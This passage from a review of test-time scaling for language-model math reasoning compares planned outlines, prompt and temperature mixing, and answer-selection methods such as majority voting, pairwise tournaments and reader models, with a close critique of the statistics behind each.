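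Training the 1.7-billion-parameter planner with the full 10,000-token limit lowered its pass@64 on AIME problems by 7.8 points compared with a 4,000-token limit, to below the untrained planner's score. A 2,000-token limit also hurt performance badly, because it cut off sound solutions before they reached an answer.

### What planning gained

These are the results on the 90 problems of AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026:

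| Executor | Planner | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (ordinary sampling) | 25.4% | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B, untrained | 25.2% | 39.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B, trained | 27.5% | 41.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | None (ordinary sampling) | 37.2% | 49.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7B, untrained | 36.8% | 52.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B, untrained | 31.6% | 49.8% | 66.7% |
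| Qwen3-4B | 1.7B, trained | 42.1% | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B, trained | 39.8% | 53.1% | 70.0% |

With the smaller executor, the untrained planner raised pass@64 by 4.5 points and left pass@1 almost unchanged, so the gain must come from successes being spread over more problems. The gain is also larger than the 1.3 points that avoiding overlap within each list could bring, which suggests that the outlines helped the executor solve some problems that it rarely solved by itself. But 4.5 points is only four problems, and with exactly 64 attempts per problem, one lucky success is enough to count a problem as solved.

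The trained planner solved another four problems, but it also raised pass@1 by about two points over ordinary sampling. With the 4B executor, the trained 1.7B planner raised pass@1 by nearly five points. Part of the gain from training therefore comes from better outlines, and pass@64 alone can't show how much.

The token limit is another possible explanation. A planner rewarded only for solutions of up to 4,000 tokens may learn to propose methods that finish quickly, which helps if many attempts would otherwise reach the 10,000-token limit before finishing. In one example from the trained planner, three of the four solutions ended without an answer. Yang found that the token limit could determine whether one model's coverage curve crossed another's, so a test with a much higher limit would be informative here too.

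The five benchmarks also included MATH-500 and the February 2026 round of HMMT, another competition for school students. Across all five, the trained planner raised pass@64 by an average of 6.4 points with the 1.7B executor and 3.6 points with the 4B one. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 13.4 points, or about four problems if the benchmark has 30. With both executors, 32 planned attempts solved slightly more problems than 64 ordinary ones, and the trained planner outperformed GuidedSampling.

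Larger planners were not generally better. Outlines from the untrained 4B planner cut the 4B executor's pass@1 from 37.2% to 31.6%, although pass@64 rose by one problem. Wang and colleagues described this trade-off between changing what the model does and keeping each attempt good.

The trained planner did not always beat the untrained one. Wu, Bai and colleagues paired both with e3-1.7B, a reasoning model that other researchers had trained to explore more. The untrained planner raised pass@64 by 4.4 points and the trained one by 3.3. The difference amounts to one problem, but it leaves open whether the extra gain from training carries over to a different executor of the same size.

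### How the outlines affected the solutions

To measure variety, Wu, Bai and colleagues had GPT-5-mini name the central concept in each solution and group solutions with matching concepts. Both planners increased the number of groups among 64 solutions. The untrained planner produced the most variety overall, while the trained one produced the most among correct solutions, with 15.9 groups per 100 correct solutions.

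In one geometry problem, 64 ordinary attempts fell into only two groups. The trained planner listed symmetry, coordinates, trigonometry and a rotation as possible approaches, and only the attempt using the rotation reached the correct answer, 104. The reasoning in that attempt was tentative to the end, and the answer was given as correct only if the earlier steps were.

Lists with more varied outlines also tended to have a higher pass@4. The rank correlation with pass@4 was 0.59 for outline variety but only 0.32 for solution variety. Wu, Bai and colleagues calculated both correlations from just 16 points, each an average over many problems, so the 0.32 could easily be due to chance.

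The executors only partly followed their outlines. GPT-5-mini rated how closely each solution followed its outline on a five-point scale. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.70 for the 1.7B executor and 0.71 for the 4B one, between "partially follows" and "mostly follows". Solutions usually began with the outline, but some switched to another approach when it did not work. Being able to switch probably helps individual attempts, but it also means that four different outlines can lead to fewer than four different solutions.

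With a fixed total of 64 attempts, the untrained planner did best with four outlines per list for the 1.7B models and eight for the 4B models. Longer lists did not consistently improve results.

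## The case that ordinary sampling is varied enough

Some researchers argue that attempts from one unchanged prompt already vary enough without methods that steer them apart. In their view, a model at a temperature near 1 takes different routes through a problem because one unusual token early in a chain changes the rest of the chain. They think a special prompt adds little variety and tends to make each attempt worse, since it replaces the model's choice of method with one the developer picked in advance. They also argue that using a better model improves results more than any rearrangement of samples from a weaker one.

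In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) argues all three points based on entries in a mathematics competition. Nitarach set out to show that varied prompts help, but concluded that this idea, though intuitive, is wrong.

### Fifty olympiad problems, eight attempts each

The competition was AIMO 3, the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, held on the contest site Kaggle. Each entry had five hours on one H100 graphics processor to answer 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999.

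Nitarach used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and ran eight attempts at each problem in parallel at a temperature of 1.0. The model could write and run Python code in each attempt. Once four attempts agreed on an answer, the system cancelled the rest. It then took a weighted vote, in which an attempt with entropy $h$ counted for $1+1/(h+0.1)$ votes. An attempt with an entropy of 0.1 counted for six votes, and a less certain one with an entropy of 0.9 counted for two.

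In the baseline, all eight attempts had the same prompt, which told the model to explore, plan, solve and verify. Nitarach wrote three alternatives to mix with it. One told the model to work out small cases and look for a pattern, another to work backwards from the constraints on the answer, and another to classify the problem and apply the standard techniques for its type. Two further prompts, used only by themselves, told the model to start with code or to write the problem as equations before coding. These are the scores:

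| Model and attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b, temperature 1.0** | |
| Eight with the original prompt | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Eight small cases | 37 |
| Eight backwards | 39 |
| Eight classify | 36 |
| Eight code first | 41, 38, 34 |
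| Eight equations first | 39 |
| **gpt-oss-120b, other temperatures** | |
| Eight original, temperature 0.5 | 38 |
| Eight original, temperature 0.8 | 40 |
| Eight original, temperature 1.2 | 37 |
| Two of each, temperature 0.5 | 36 |
| **gpt-oss-20b, temperature 1.0** | |
| Eight original | 31.0 (mean of 35, 28 and 30) |
| Thirty-two original | 26 |

Nitarach concludes that a high temperature already supplies nearly all the useful variety and supports this with an estimate that the attempts' errors are not positively correlated. On this account, the mixes failed because the weaker prompts lowered accuracy more than their variety raised it.

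### How much the scores can show

The 21 baseline runs differed only by chance and hardware load, yet their scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. (The submission log lists only 18 of these runs, but their mean is also 39.3.) A single run of another setup would have to score 35 or less, or 43 or more, to stand out clearly from that spread. Among the runs with eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b, only the last code-first run did, with 34, and one baseline run also scored 34. The code-first prompt also shows that one run can mislead, since its first score, 41, beat every mix, but its next two were 38 and 34.

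Nitarach describes the relationship between diversity and score as monotonic, with each step towards more varied prompts lowering the score, but the data don't establish this. The score went from 39.3 to 40 when alternatives replaced three of the eight original prompts, stayed at 40 when they replaced five, and fell to 38 when they replaced six. These differences are well within the noise. The three mixes averaged 39.3, the same as the baseline, with a margin of error of about two points either way. So the study found no benefit from mixing prompts, but it can't rule out a gain or loss of two problems in 50.

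The claim that the special prompts are weaker has better support. Seven runs that each used a single special prompt for all eight attempts averaged 37.7, 1.6 points below the baseline. Even this difference is of borderline statistical significance.

If the alternative prompts are weaker, it is a little surprising that the mixes did not do worse. The average solo scores of the prompts in each mix, weighted by their share of the mix, are 38.6, 38.2 and 37.8, while the mixes scored 40, 40 and 38. The difference of about one point could easily be chance, and a mix's score under voting need not match the average of its prompts' solo scores. But the difference would also be expected if variety helped slightly and the weaker prompts cancelled the gain.

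Nitarach's critical test was the even mix at a temperature of 0.5, where random sampling supplies less variety and mixing prompts should help more. The mix scored 36, and the original prompt scored 38 at the same temperature. Each score comes from one run, and two identical setups would often differ by that much.

The prompts limit the conclusion further. The original prompt includes instructions to consider several strategies before committing to one, to use concrete examples, and to try working backwards when stuck. The model's eight attempts with it could therefore use most of the strategies in the alternative prompts. The alternatives are also much shorter and leave out most of the original's advice on checking, so strategy is not the only difference between them and the original.

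Nitarach also used the same strategies for all 50 problems. Working out small cases is a natural way to start a counting problem but a poor way to start many geometry problems. Planned outlines and lists of concepts are meant to fit the advice to each problem, but Nitarach did not test either. The study is evidence against using a fixed set of general strategies, consistent with what Wang, Chen and colleagues found for general roles and for varied prompts under a majority vote.

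### A better model against better sampling

Changing the model had much larger effects than changing the prompt. Two other open models, Nemotron-Super-120B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved only 23 problems each, but they made 3 and 16 attempts per problem, respectively, instead of eight. The cleanest comparison is with gpt-oss-20b, which solved 8.3 fewer problems than gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt, temperature and number of attempts. That gap is about four times the two points that Nitarach takes as the typical effect of a prompt. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, while gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

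The difference in capability between the larger and smaller models appears only when the problems are hard enough. On AIME 2025, with tools, OpenAI reports 97.9% for the larger model and 98.7% for the smaller one.

More attempts did not make up for the weaker model. With three attempts per problem, gpt-oss-20b averaged 28.3; with eight, it averaged 31.0; and its one run with 32 scored 26. The entry had only about 340 seconds per problem, and Nitarach attributes the low score to 32 simultaneous attempts leaving too little time for each. This is plausible, but the supporting figures for accuracy per attempt are calculated from the scores themselves, using a formula that assumes all problems are equally difficult.

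Nitarach also points to the history of the prize. The first competition's winner solved 29 problems with 48 attempts per problem, and the second's solved 34 with 64 attempts and a specially trained model. In the third, an off-the-shelf model solved 42 in its best run with only eight attempts per problem. The problems were different each time, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the upward trend is clear enough.

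The argument is strong as practical advice for this competition, because both gpt-oss models fit on the same processor and the better one cost nothing extra. But for someone who pays for each token, several attempts with a cheap model can beat one attempt with an expensive one and still cost less, as Brown and colleagues found for software bugs. The size of the gap between two models is also weak evidence of whether prompts help either of them. A developer who already uses the best available model can only improve the sampling or the selector.

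### Elaborate prompts under a majority vote

A much broader comparison supports the claim that simple prompts are better when there are many attempts. In *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of prompting on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, a version of it with larger numbers, MATH-500, and high-school biology, chemistry and physics.

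The simplest prompts were the bare question and chain-of-thought, which adds only "Let's think step by step." Least-to-most prompting has the model break the question into smaller ones. Step-back prompting has it name the relevant principles first, and analogical prompting has it recall and solve a similar problem. For each of these five, Liu and colleagues sampled the same prompt many times and took a majority vote. The other three strategies were iterative: repeated self-correction, debate between copies of the model, and Tree-of-Thoughts.

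Some elaborate prompts did better than chain-of-thought with one or a few attempts. As the number of attempts grew, chain-of-thought overtook them, and it had the best average across the benchmarks for all six models. The same happened when Liu and colleagues spent the same amount on tokens for each strategy instead of giving each the same number of attempts.

The pattern held for about 80% of model-benchmark combinations. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, for example, least-to-most prompting was best with one attempt and chain-of-thought with 3 to 10, but step-back prompting was best with 20 to 1,000.

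### Why the ranking changes as votes accumulate

Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to majority voting converging to the model's most likely answer. They call a question easy for a given prompt if the most likely answer is right, and hard if it is wrong. More votes therefore help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. If the right answer ties for first place with others, the vote ends up choosing among them at random.

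A prompt that is more accurate with a single attempt can therefore be less accurate when many attempts are put to a vote. Suppose least-to-most prompting gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, while chain-of-thought prompting gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time. Least-to-most is better for a single attempt, but with enough votes, the most common answer will almost always be wrong for least-to-most and right for chain-of-thought.

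The order can also change when both prompts favour the right answer. On one GSM8K question with three possible answers, the probabilities were 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01 with step-back prompting and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 with chain-of-thought, the right answer first in each case. These are the chances that a majority vote is correct:

| Attempts | Step-back | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
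| 3 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.769 |

What counts in a long vote is the lead over the runner-up, which is 0.29 for step-back and 0.40 for chain-of-thought. If $p_1$ is the probability of the right answer and $p_2$ that of the likeliest wrong one, the expected lead after $N$ attempts is $N(p_1-p_2)$, while the random variation in the lead grows only with $\sqrt N$. Liu and colleagues use this to predict the result of a vote as

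$$P(\text{correct})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(p_1-p_2)\sqrt N}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula treats the two counts as independent, although an attempt that gives one answer can't also give the other, so it makes the vote look slightly more reliable than it is. Even so, with probabilities estimated from 40 samples per question, its error for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K was below one percentage point from 10 attempts upwards.

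Chain-of-thought had the largest share of easy questions on every model, and in most cases its wrong answers were the most evenly scattered. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed instructions steer the model towards a few particular answers, some of them wrong, while a simple prompt leaves it free to explore. If so, the elaborate prompts reduce variety, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

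Liu and colleagues used the shares of easy and hard questions to calculate the accuracy each prompt would reach with unlimited votes. Chain-of-thought led least-to-most, the best of the elaborate prompts, by only 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the model. Analogical prompting was far worse on several models.

The theory also predicts that voting lowers accuracy on problems that a model usually gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) confirms this for two families of small models, for which majority voting reduced accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of GPQA-Diamond problems.

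In all these comparisons, every attempt at a question used the same strategy. Liu and colleagues therefore show that an elaborate prompt is usually a poor replacement for a simple one, but these comparisons don't show whether several prompts together beat one. One of their experiments suggests that different questions suit different prompts. When they used the answer key to pick the best prompt for each question, a single attempt by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 65.4% on GPQA. Without the answer key, the same model reached only a little over 30%, even with 100 votes.

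That is an upper limit no real system could reach, and part of it may come from picking prompts that succeeded by chance. When Qwen had to choose the prompt itself on GSM8K, it chose chain-of-thought for 99.7% of the questions and gained almost nothing. Matching prompts to problems may help a lot, but a model of this size could not do it.

### Mixing temperatures

Temperature affects how much variety random sampling supplies, and it can differ between attempts. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They made 1,024 attempts per problem at each temperature except 0, where one was enough. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH500, LiveCodeBench for programming, and Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what people believe.

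When a problem counted as solved if any temperature solved it, coverage averaged 7.3 points higher than with 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6. However, pooling the temperatures also gave the model twelve times as many attempts. A fairer test, using Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, compared similar numbers of attempts. Raising the number at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no further problems, while spreading a similar number over all the temperatures raised coverage by 6.67 points, or two problems out of 30.

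With so many attempts, a model may guess some answers correctly. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe therefore had GPT-5 compare the model's reasoning with a written solution for every AIME problem with a success rate below 3%. The 13,312 attempts at first seemed to solve extra problems, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning invalid, so the researchers did not count those problems as solved.

Two problems are still a small sample. If a model solves a problem once in 13,000 attempts on average, more than a third of 13,000-attempt runs will never solve it, so two runs of that length can differ by chance. Their case study has the same weakness. The problem is to find how many zeros $\sin(7\pi\sin 5x)$ has between 0 and $2\pi$. Two of 1,024 attempts solved it at a temperature of 0.7, and none did at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would fail about 14% of the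 time.

These gains are also hard to use without a reliable checker, because an answer that appears only twice in a thousand attempts won't win a vote. Average single-attempt accuracy barely changed with temperature, since the easy problems were solved at every temperature.

To reduce computation, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe removed temperatures 0.1 through 0.3 and stopped early on easy problems. Each round adds one attempt at every temperature. Sampling ends when at least 80% of the attempts at each temperature agree and the most common answer is the same at every temperature. On the mathematics benchmarks, this saved between 25% and 54% of the computation without reducing coverage, but it still took several times as much computation as using one temperature.

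### When one temperature is enough

A mixture of temperatures may look good only because the single temperature it is compared with is a poor choice. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested this with four models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. They typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. They then used the success rates to calculate the best way to divide any number of attempts among the temperatures.

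This ideal mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. But most of the advantage disappeared if the single temperature could change with the number of attempts. Spreading the attempts evenly over the temperatures did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice without tuning data.

The success rate on almost every problem had a single peak as the temperature rose. Problems differed in where the peak was, which seems to favour a mixture, but the peaks were usually wide enough for a compromise to work. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures. Each has a success rate of $p_E$ at its own best temperature, close to zero at the other's, and $p_C$ at a temperature in between. An even split of $K$ attempts between the two best temperatures fails on each problem with probability $(1-p_E)^{K/2}$, and using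 the compromise for all of them fails with probability $(1-p_C)^K$. For small success rates these are close to $e^{-p_EK/2}$ and $e^{-p_CK}$, so the split is better only if

$$p_E>2p_C.$$

With 100 attempts and a $p_E$ of 0.02, the split solves each problem 64% of the time. A compromise solves each problem 78% of the time if its success rate is 0.015, but only 39% of the time if its rate is 0.005. The threshold is a little lower if each problem's best temperature also works somewhat on the other problem. For bell-shaped curves, Orly and colleagues put it at about 1.65 instead of 2.

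They therefore measured, for each problem, the range of temperatures at which the success rate was at least half its best value. The range narrowed only with the logarithm of difficulty, and many hard problems still shared a workable temperature.

The best temperature does change with difficulty on average. This matters less than it might, because for any given number of attempts only some problems are sensitive to the choice. Suppose that a poor temperature halves the success rate. With 100 attempts, the effect on three problems would be:

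| Success rate, good and poor temperature | pass@100, good temperature | pass@100, poor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 and 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

For a developer planning about 100 attempts per problem, temperature makes much difference only on problems that take very roughly 100 attempts to solve, so the developer can choose the temperature that suits those. Someone planning 1,000 attempts would tune for harder problems and may need a different temperature.

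This explains why a single temperature can seem worse than it is. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe compared their mixtures with temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, which may not be the best choices for thousands of attempts. A tuned temperature might have solved one or both of the two extra AIME problems, but Orly and colleagues did not use AIME, so this is untested.

Tuning requires problems with known answers, but they don't have to match the eventual problems closely. Orly and colleagues distorted the mix of difficulties in their tuning data and then tested the chosen temperatures on the original mix. Even with severe distortions, about 90% of the choices lost less than 10% in performance.

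The results above all concern pass@k. Nitarach ran a small test with voting at four temperatures, but the scores of 38, 40, 39.3 and 37 are too close, given the noise, to show which temperature is best.

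## The case that choosing among the answers is the limit

A better pool of attempts doesn't help if the selector picks a wrong answer from it. Researchers who see selection as the main limit would therefore improve the selector before making the attempts more varied.

In the experiment with 10,000 attempts per problem, Brown and colleagues plotted the share of right answers for each GSM8K and MATH problem, and on many problems it was small but above zero. These problems count towards coverage, but voting usually gets them wrong however many attempts the model makes.

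### What a majority vote converges to

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 30% of its attempts scatter over answers that almost never repeat. All of eight attempts miss the right answer with probability $0.7^8$, so pass@8 is 94%, but a vote does far worse:

| Attempts | pass@k | Chance that the vote is right |
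|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 94% | 37% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | below 0.01% |

The last column assumes that the software breaks ties at random. With eight attempts, the vote is still more accurate than a single attempt because it filters out the scattered answers. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the answer with a 40% probability eventually outvotes the one with 30%.

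Wang, Chen and colleagues contrast voting with best-of-N in their study of added prompts. A vote over many samples is reliably right only if the right answer is the most probable one, while the accuracy of best-of-N approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, provided the right answer has a nonzero probability. The best-of-N result assumes a perfect checker, which makes it equivalent to pass@k, so a real reward model may not match it.

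Voting is still a sensible default because, on most benchmarks, the most probable answer is right more often than a single attempt. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) found in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* that voting raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 8.5 points on 200 problems from MATH-500, with a 95% interval from 4 to 13.

### Why varied prompts can leave a vote no better

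When attempts use a mixture of prompts, the vote converges to the answer with the highest average probability across the prompts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. On the first, prompt A gives the right answer 50% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, while prompt B gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 50%. On the second, the prompts swap these rates.

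Eight attempts with prompt A cover 78% of the problems on average, while four attempts with each prompt cover 96%. A vote over many attempts with prompt A gets the first problem right and the second wrong. When attempts are split evenly between the prompts, the right answer averages 30% of attempts and the wrong one 40% on both problems, so the vote gets both wrong. The added variety therefore raises coverage but makes the vote less accurate.

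The result depends on the prompts leading to the same wrong answer. If prompt B led to a different wrong answer from prompt A, the two wrong answers would average 15% and 25%, and the right answer would win both votes with 30%. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore show only that varied prompts don't guarantee a better vote, though they guarantee better coverage under the two conditions of the earlier theorem.

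Their experiment supports this. On MATH with GPT-4o-mini, the added prompts that had raised coverage produced no consistent gain under a majority vote. They also had the model score its own solutions, kept the ten highest-scoring ones, and counted a problem as solved if any of the ten was right. The prompts did help on this measure, but a final answer still has to be chosen from the ten.

### The gap in the olympiad competition

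In the AIMO 3 competition, gpt-oss-120b solved 39.3 of 50 problems on average by voting over eight attempts, and 42 in its best run. The hosts estimated the same model's pass@20 at about 45.5, with a 95% interval from 43 to 48, and its pass@100 at about 49. Nitarach calls the difference "selection loss". He argues that the right answer was among the eight attempts but a more common wrong answer outvoted it, and that a good checker could recover part of the loss.

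He gives the gap between the best vote score (42) and pass@20 (45.5) as six points, but it is only 3.5. The gap is about six points when measured from the mean score of 39.3, which is also the fairer baseline because the best of 21 runs partly reflects luck.

Neither figure measures selection alone, since the vote had at most eight attempts and pass@20 had twenty. Pass@8 would settle the matter, but Nitarach does not report it. A power law drawn through the hosts' two figures puts it at about 39, no higher than the average vote score, so the twelve extra attempts could account for most of the gap. The extrapolation is crude, though, and the true figure must be somewhat higher if right answers ever lost the vote. The hosts' pass@20 is also for the private set of problems, and Nitarach doesn't say whether his scores come from the same set.

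The pass@100 figure is better support for the general view. Given 100 attempts, gpt-oss-120b can reach the right answer to nearly every problem in the set, and since answers range from 0 to 99,999, lucky guesses can't explain much of that. A perfect checker choosing among those attempts would solve nearly ten more problems than the vote did. But generating 100 attempts would take far more computing time than the competition allowed, so this gap too is partly due to a limit on sampling.

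### Scoring each attempt separately

With a reward model, a right answer can in principle win even if it appears only once, but Brown and colleagues gained almost nothing from larger pools this way. Wang, Chen and colleagues derived how accurate the scores need to be. Suppose each score is the solution's true quality plus random noise of size $\sigma$, and one correct solution is better than every wrong one by at least $\gamma$. For $N$ attempts,

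$$P(\text{the correct solution misses the top } k)\le\frac{N-1}{k}\,e^{-\gamma^2/4\sigma^2}.$$

If $\gamma$ is four times $\sigma$, the correct solution misses the top ten of 100 at most 18% of the time. The same guarantee for first place requires $\gamma$ to be about five times $\sigma$. The upper bound on the miss rate rises in proportion to the number of attempts, because each wrong solution is another chance for the noise to produce a high score. A larger pool therefore needs a more accurate scorer to keep the same guarantee.

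The derivation assumes that errors in the scores are random and independent. If a reward model consistently scores a certain kind of wrong solution above correct ones on a problem, it has no true margin $\gamma$ on that problem, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Comparing attempts in pairs

A model may find it easier to say which of two solutions is better than to give each a mark out of ten, because it doesn't need a consistent standard for what a seven means. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) tests this on programming problems. It has a model compare pairs of candidates, then fits a strength $s_i$ to each candidate so that

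$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}},$$

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The candidate with the greatest strength wins. This selector did better than separate scores. With 20 candidates per problem, even 14 separate judgments of each candidate picked an acceptable program for only 26% of the hard problems.

A simpler rule compares every pair and returns the candidate with the most wins. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that this works if the judge is right about every pair with one correct and one wrong solution. Suppose there are $G$ correct solutions and $B$ wrong ones. Each correct solution beats all the wrong ones, so it has at least $B$ wins. A wrong solution can beat only the other wrong ones, so it has at most $B-1$. The winner is therefore correct, however the judge decides between two correct or two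 wrong solutions.

Comparing every pair among 64 solutions takes 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only 63, but one bad decision can eliminate the right answer. If only one of the 64 solutions is correct, it has to win six matches in a row. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, that happens only 26% of the time.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) tries to make each match more reliable. Several verifiers each compare the two solutions on a different aspect, and the solution that most of them prefer advances. If three independent verifiers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time, and the lone correct solution survives six matches 52% of the time. If the verifiers all make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 26%. Verifiers built from language models share errors, as the paper acknowledges, so the real chance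 lies between these two figures.

Pairwise comparison is not always better. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares a proof-scoring system, ProofGrader, with an all-pairs tournament and a knockout tournament. The tournaments picked better proofs than random choice, but ProofGrader beat them at every pool size tested. Its advantage seems to come from the quality of the scorer and the context it has about each problem. That context may not be available for a new problem. These results are compatible with *OpenDeepThink* if pairwise comparison helps mainly when the judge has no firm standard to grade against.

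### Reading all the attempts and writing a new answer

Methods that score or compare attempts return one of them unchanged, so they leave most of the reasoning unused. A model can instead read the whole pool and write a new solution. *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a simple version. A model solves the problem 8 or 16 times separately. Software shortens the chains to fit in one prompt and shuffles them, since a model may favour chains in certain positions. A reader, by default the same model, is then instructed to evaluate each chain critically instead of following the majority, and to work out the answer again if all the chains look wrong.

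Because the vote, the reader and pass@8 all use the same pool, this is a much cleaner measure of selection loss than the AIMO figures. These are the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition-style problems, for seven models from 2025. The last column is the share of the distance from the vote to pass@8 that the reader recovered:

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 8 | Reader | pass@8 | Share recovered |
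|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.8% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 67.3% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 84.0% | 9% |
| GLM 4.6 | 74.1% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 90.0% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.0% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% | −12% |
| Claude 4.5 | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.0% | −34% |

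The vote scored between 6 and 19 points below coverage for every model, which strongly supports the view that right answers get lost in selection. Recovering them is harder, and the seven readers together closed about a quarter of the gap, nearly all of it with two models. The share closed for GPT-5 looks large partly because its vote was unusually poor, below its own average for a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the vote reached 73.0%, the reader 82.5% and coverage 91.0%, so the reader closed 53% of the gap. Claude's reader still scored below its vote. Differences of a point or two in either direction could be chance.

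Some of the gap between the vote and coverage may be unrecoverable. With 16 attempts at each GPQA-Diamond question, GPT-5's reader scored 87.2%, the vote scored 86.4%, and coverage was 97.5%. The reader recovered only 7% of the gap. But these questions have four options, so lucky guesses inflate coverage, and no reader can identify a lucky guess from its reasoning.

Wang, Guo and colleagues also tested a small DeepSeek model on 10,000 training problems with 16 chains each. Where fewer than half the chains were right, the reader solved more than 500 problems and failed to solve about 1,400. Where more than half were right, it got only about 30 wrong. The reader did not simply follow the majority, though a vote would also have solved some of the 500, because the right answer needs only more votes than any other answer.

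Reading chains also seems to take a different skill from solving problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves only 12.8% of AIME 2025 by itself, less than the small DeepSeek model, but when it read that model's chains, its answers were more accurate than the chains were on average. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), also from Meituan, describes the method similarly and adds that its lead over majority voting grows with the amount of computation.

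### Whether a reader can go beyond the pool

A selector can't do better than coverage, but a reader writes a new solution, so it might get a problem right when every attempt in the pool was wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that this potential, measured as the share of problems on which at least one of four readings was right, often exceeds coverage. On their four main benchmarks, it did so in only one comparison, by a single problem. On a set of olympiad problems, it exceeded coverage for two of five models, by about three points, although four readings are also four more chances to solve the problem.

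In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) had two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models read their own attempts and write new ones over several rounds. Accuracy never rose above the pass@4 of the original attempts. They conclude that a model without special training can't build a correct solution out of wrong ones.

In the same study, raising the sampling temperature made the reader more accurate but didn't improve single attempts. At a temperature of 0.6, single attempts by Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 65.8% on three competitions, coverage was 81.0%, and the reader reached 74.1%. At 1.0, the figures were 65.7%, 81.7% and 75.2%. The reader closed 55% of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage at 0.6, and 59% at 1.0. The table above measures the gap from the vote instead, which gives lower shares, so the two sets of shares shouldn't be compared.

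Aggarwal and colleagues then trained the two stages together, in a method called ParaGator. For each problem the model writes several attempts, which earn a pass@k reward. The same model reads the attempts and writes a final solution, which earns a reward only if it is correct. They compared this with other ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base, averaging over four competition benchmarks:

| Training | One attempt | pass@4 | Reader, after three rounds |
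|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 33.6% | 28.1% |
| Reader only, on stored attempts | 19.7% | 27.4% | 31.5% |
| Both stages, ordinary reward for the attempts | 24.9% | 33.2% | 27.5% |
| ParaGator | 26.2% | 37.2% | 34.0% |

(Aggarwal and colleagues print 33.2% as ParaGator's average pass@4, but the scores on the four benchmarks average 37.2%. The printed figure matches the row above it.)

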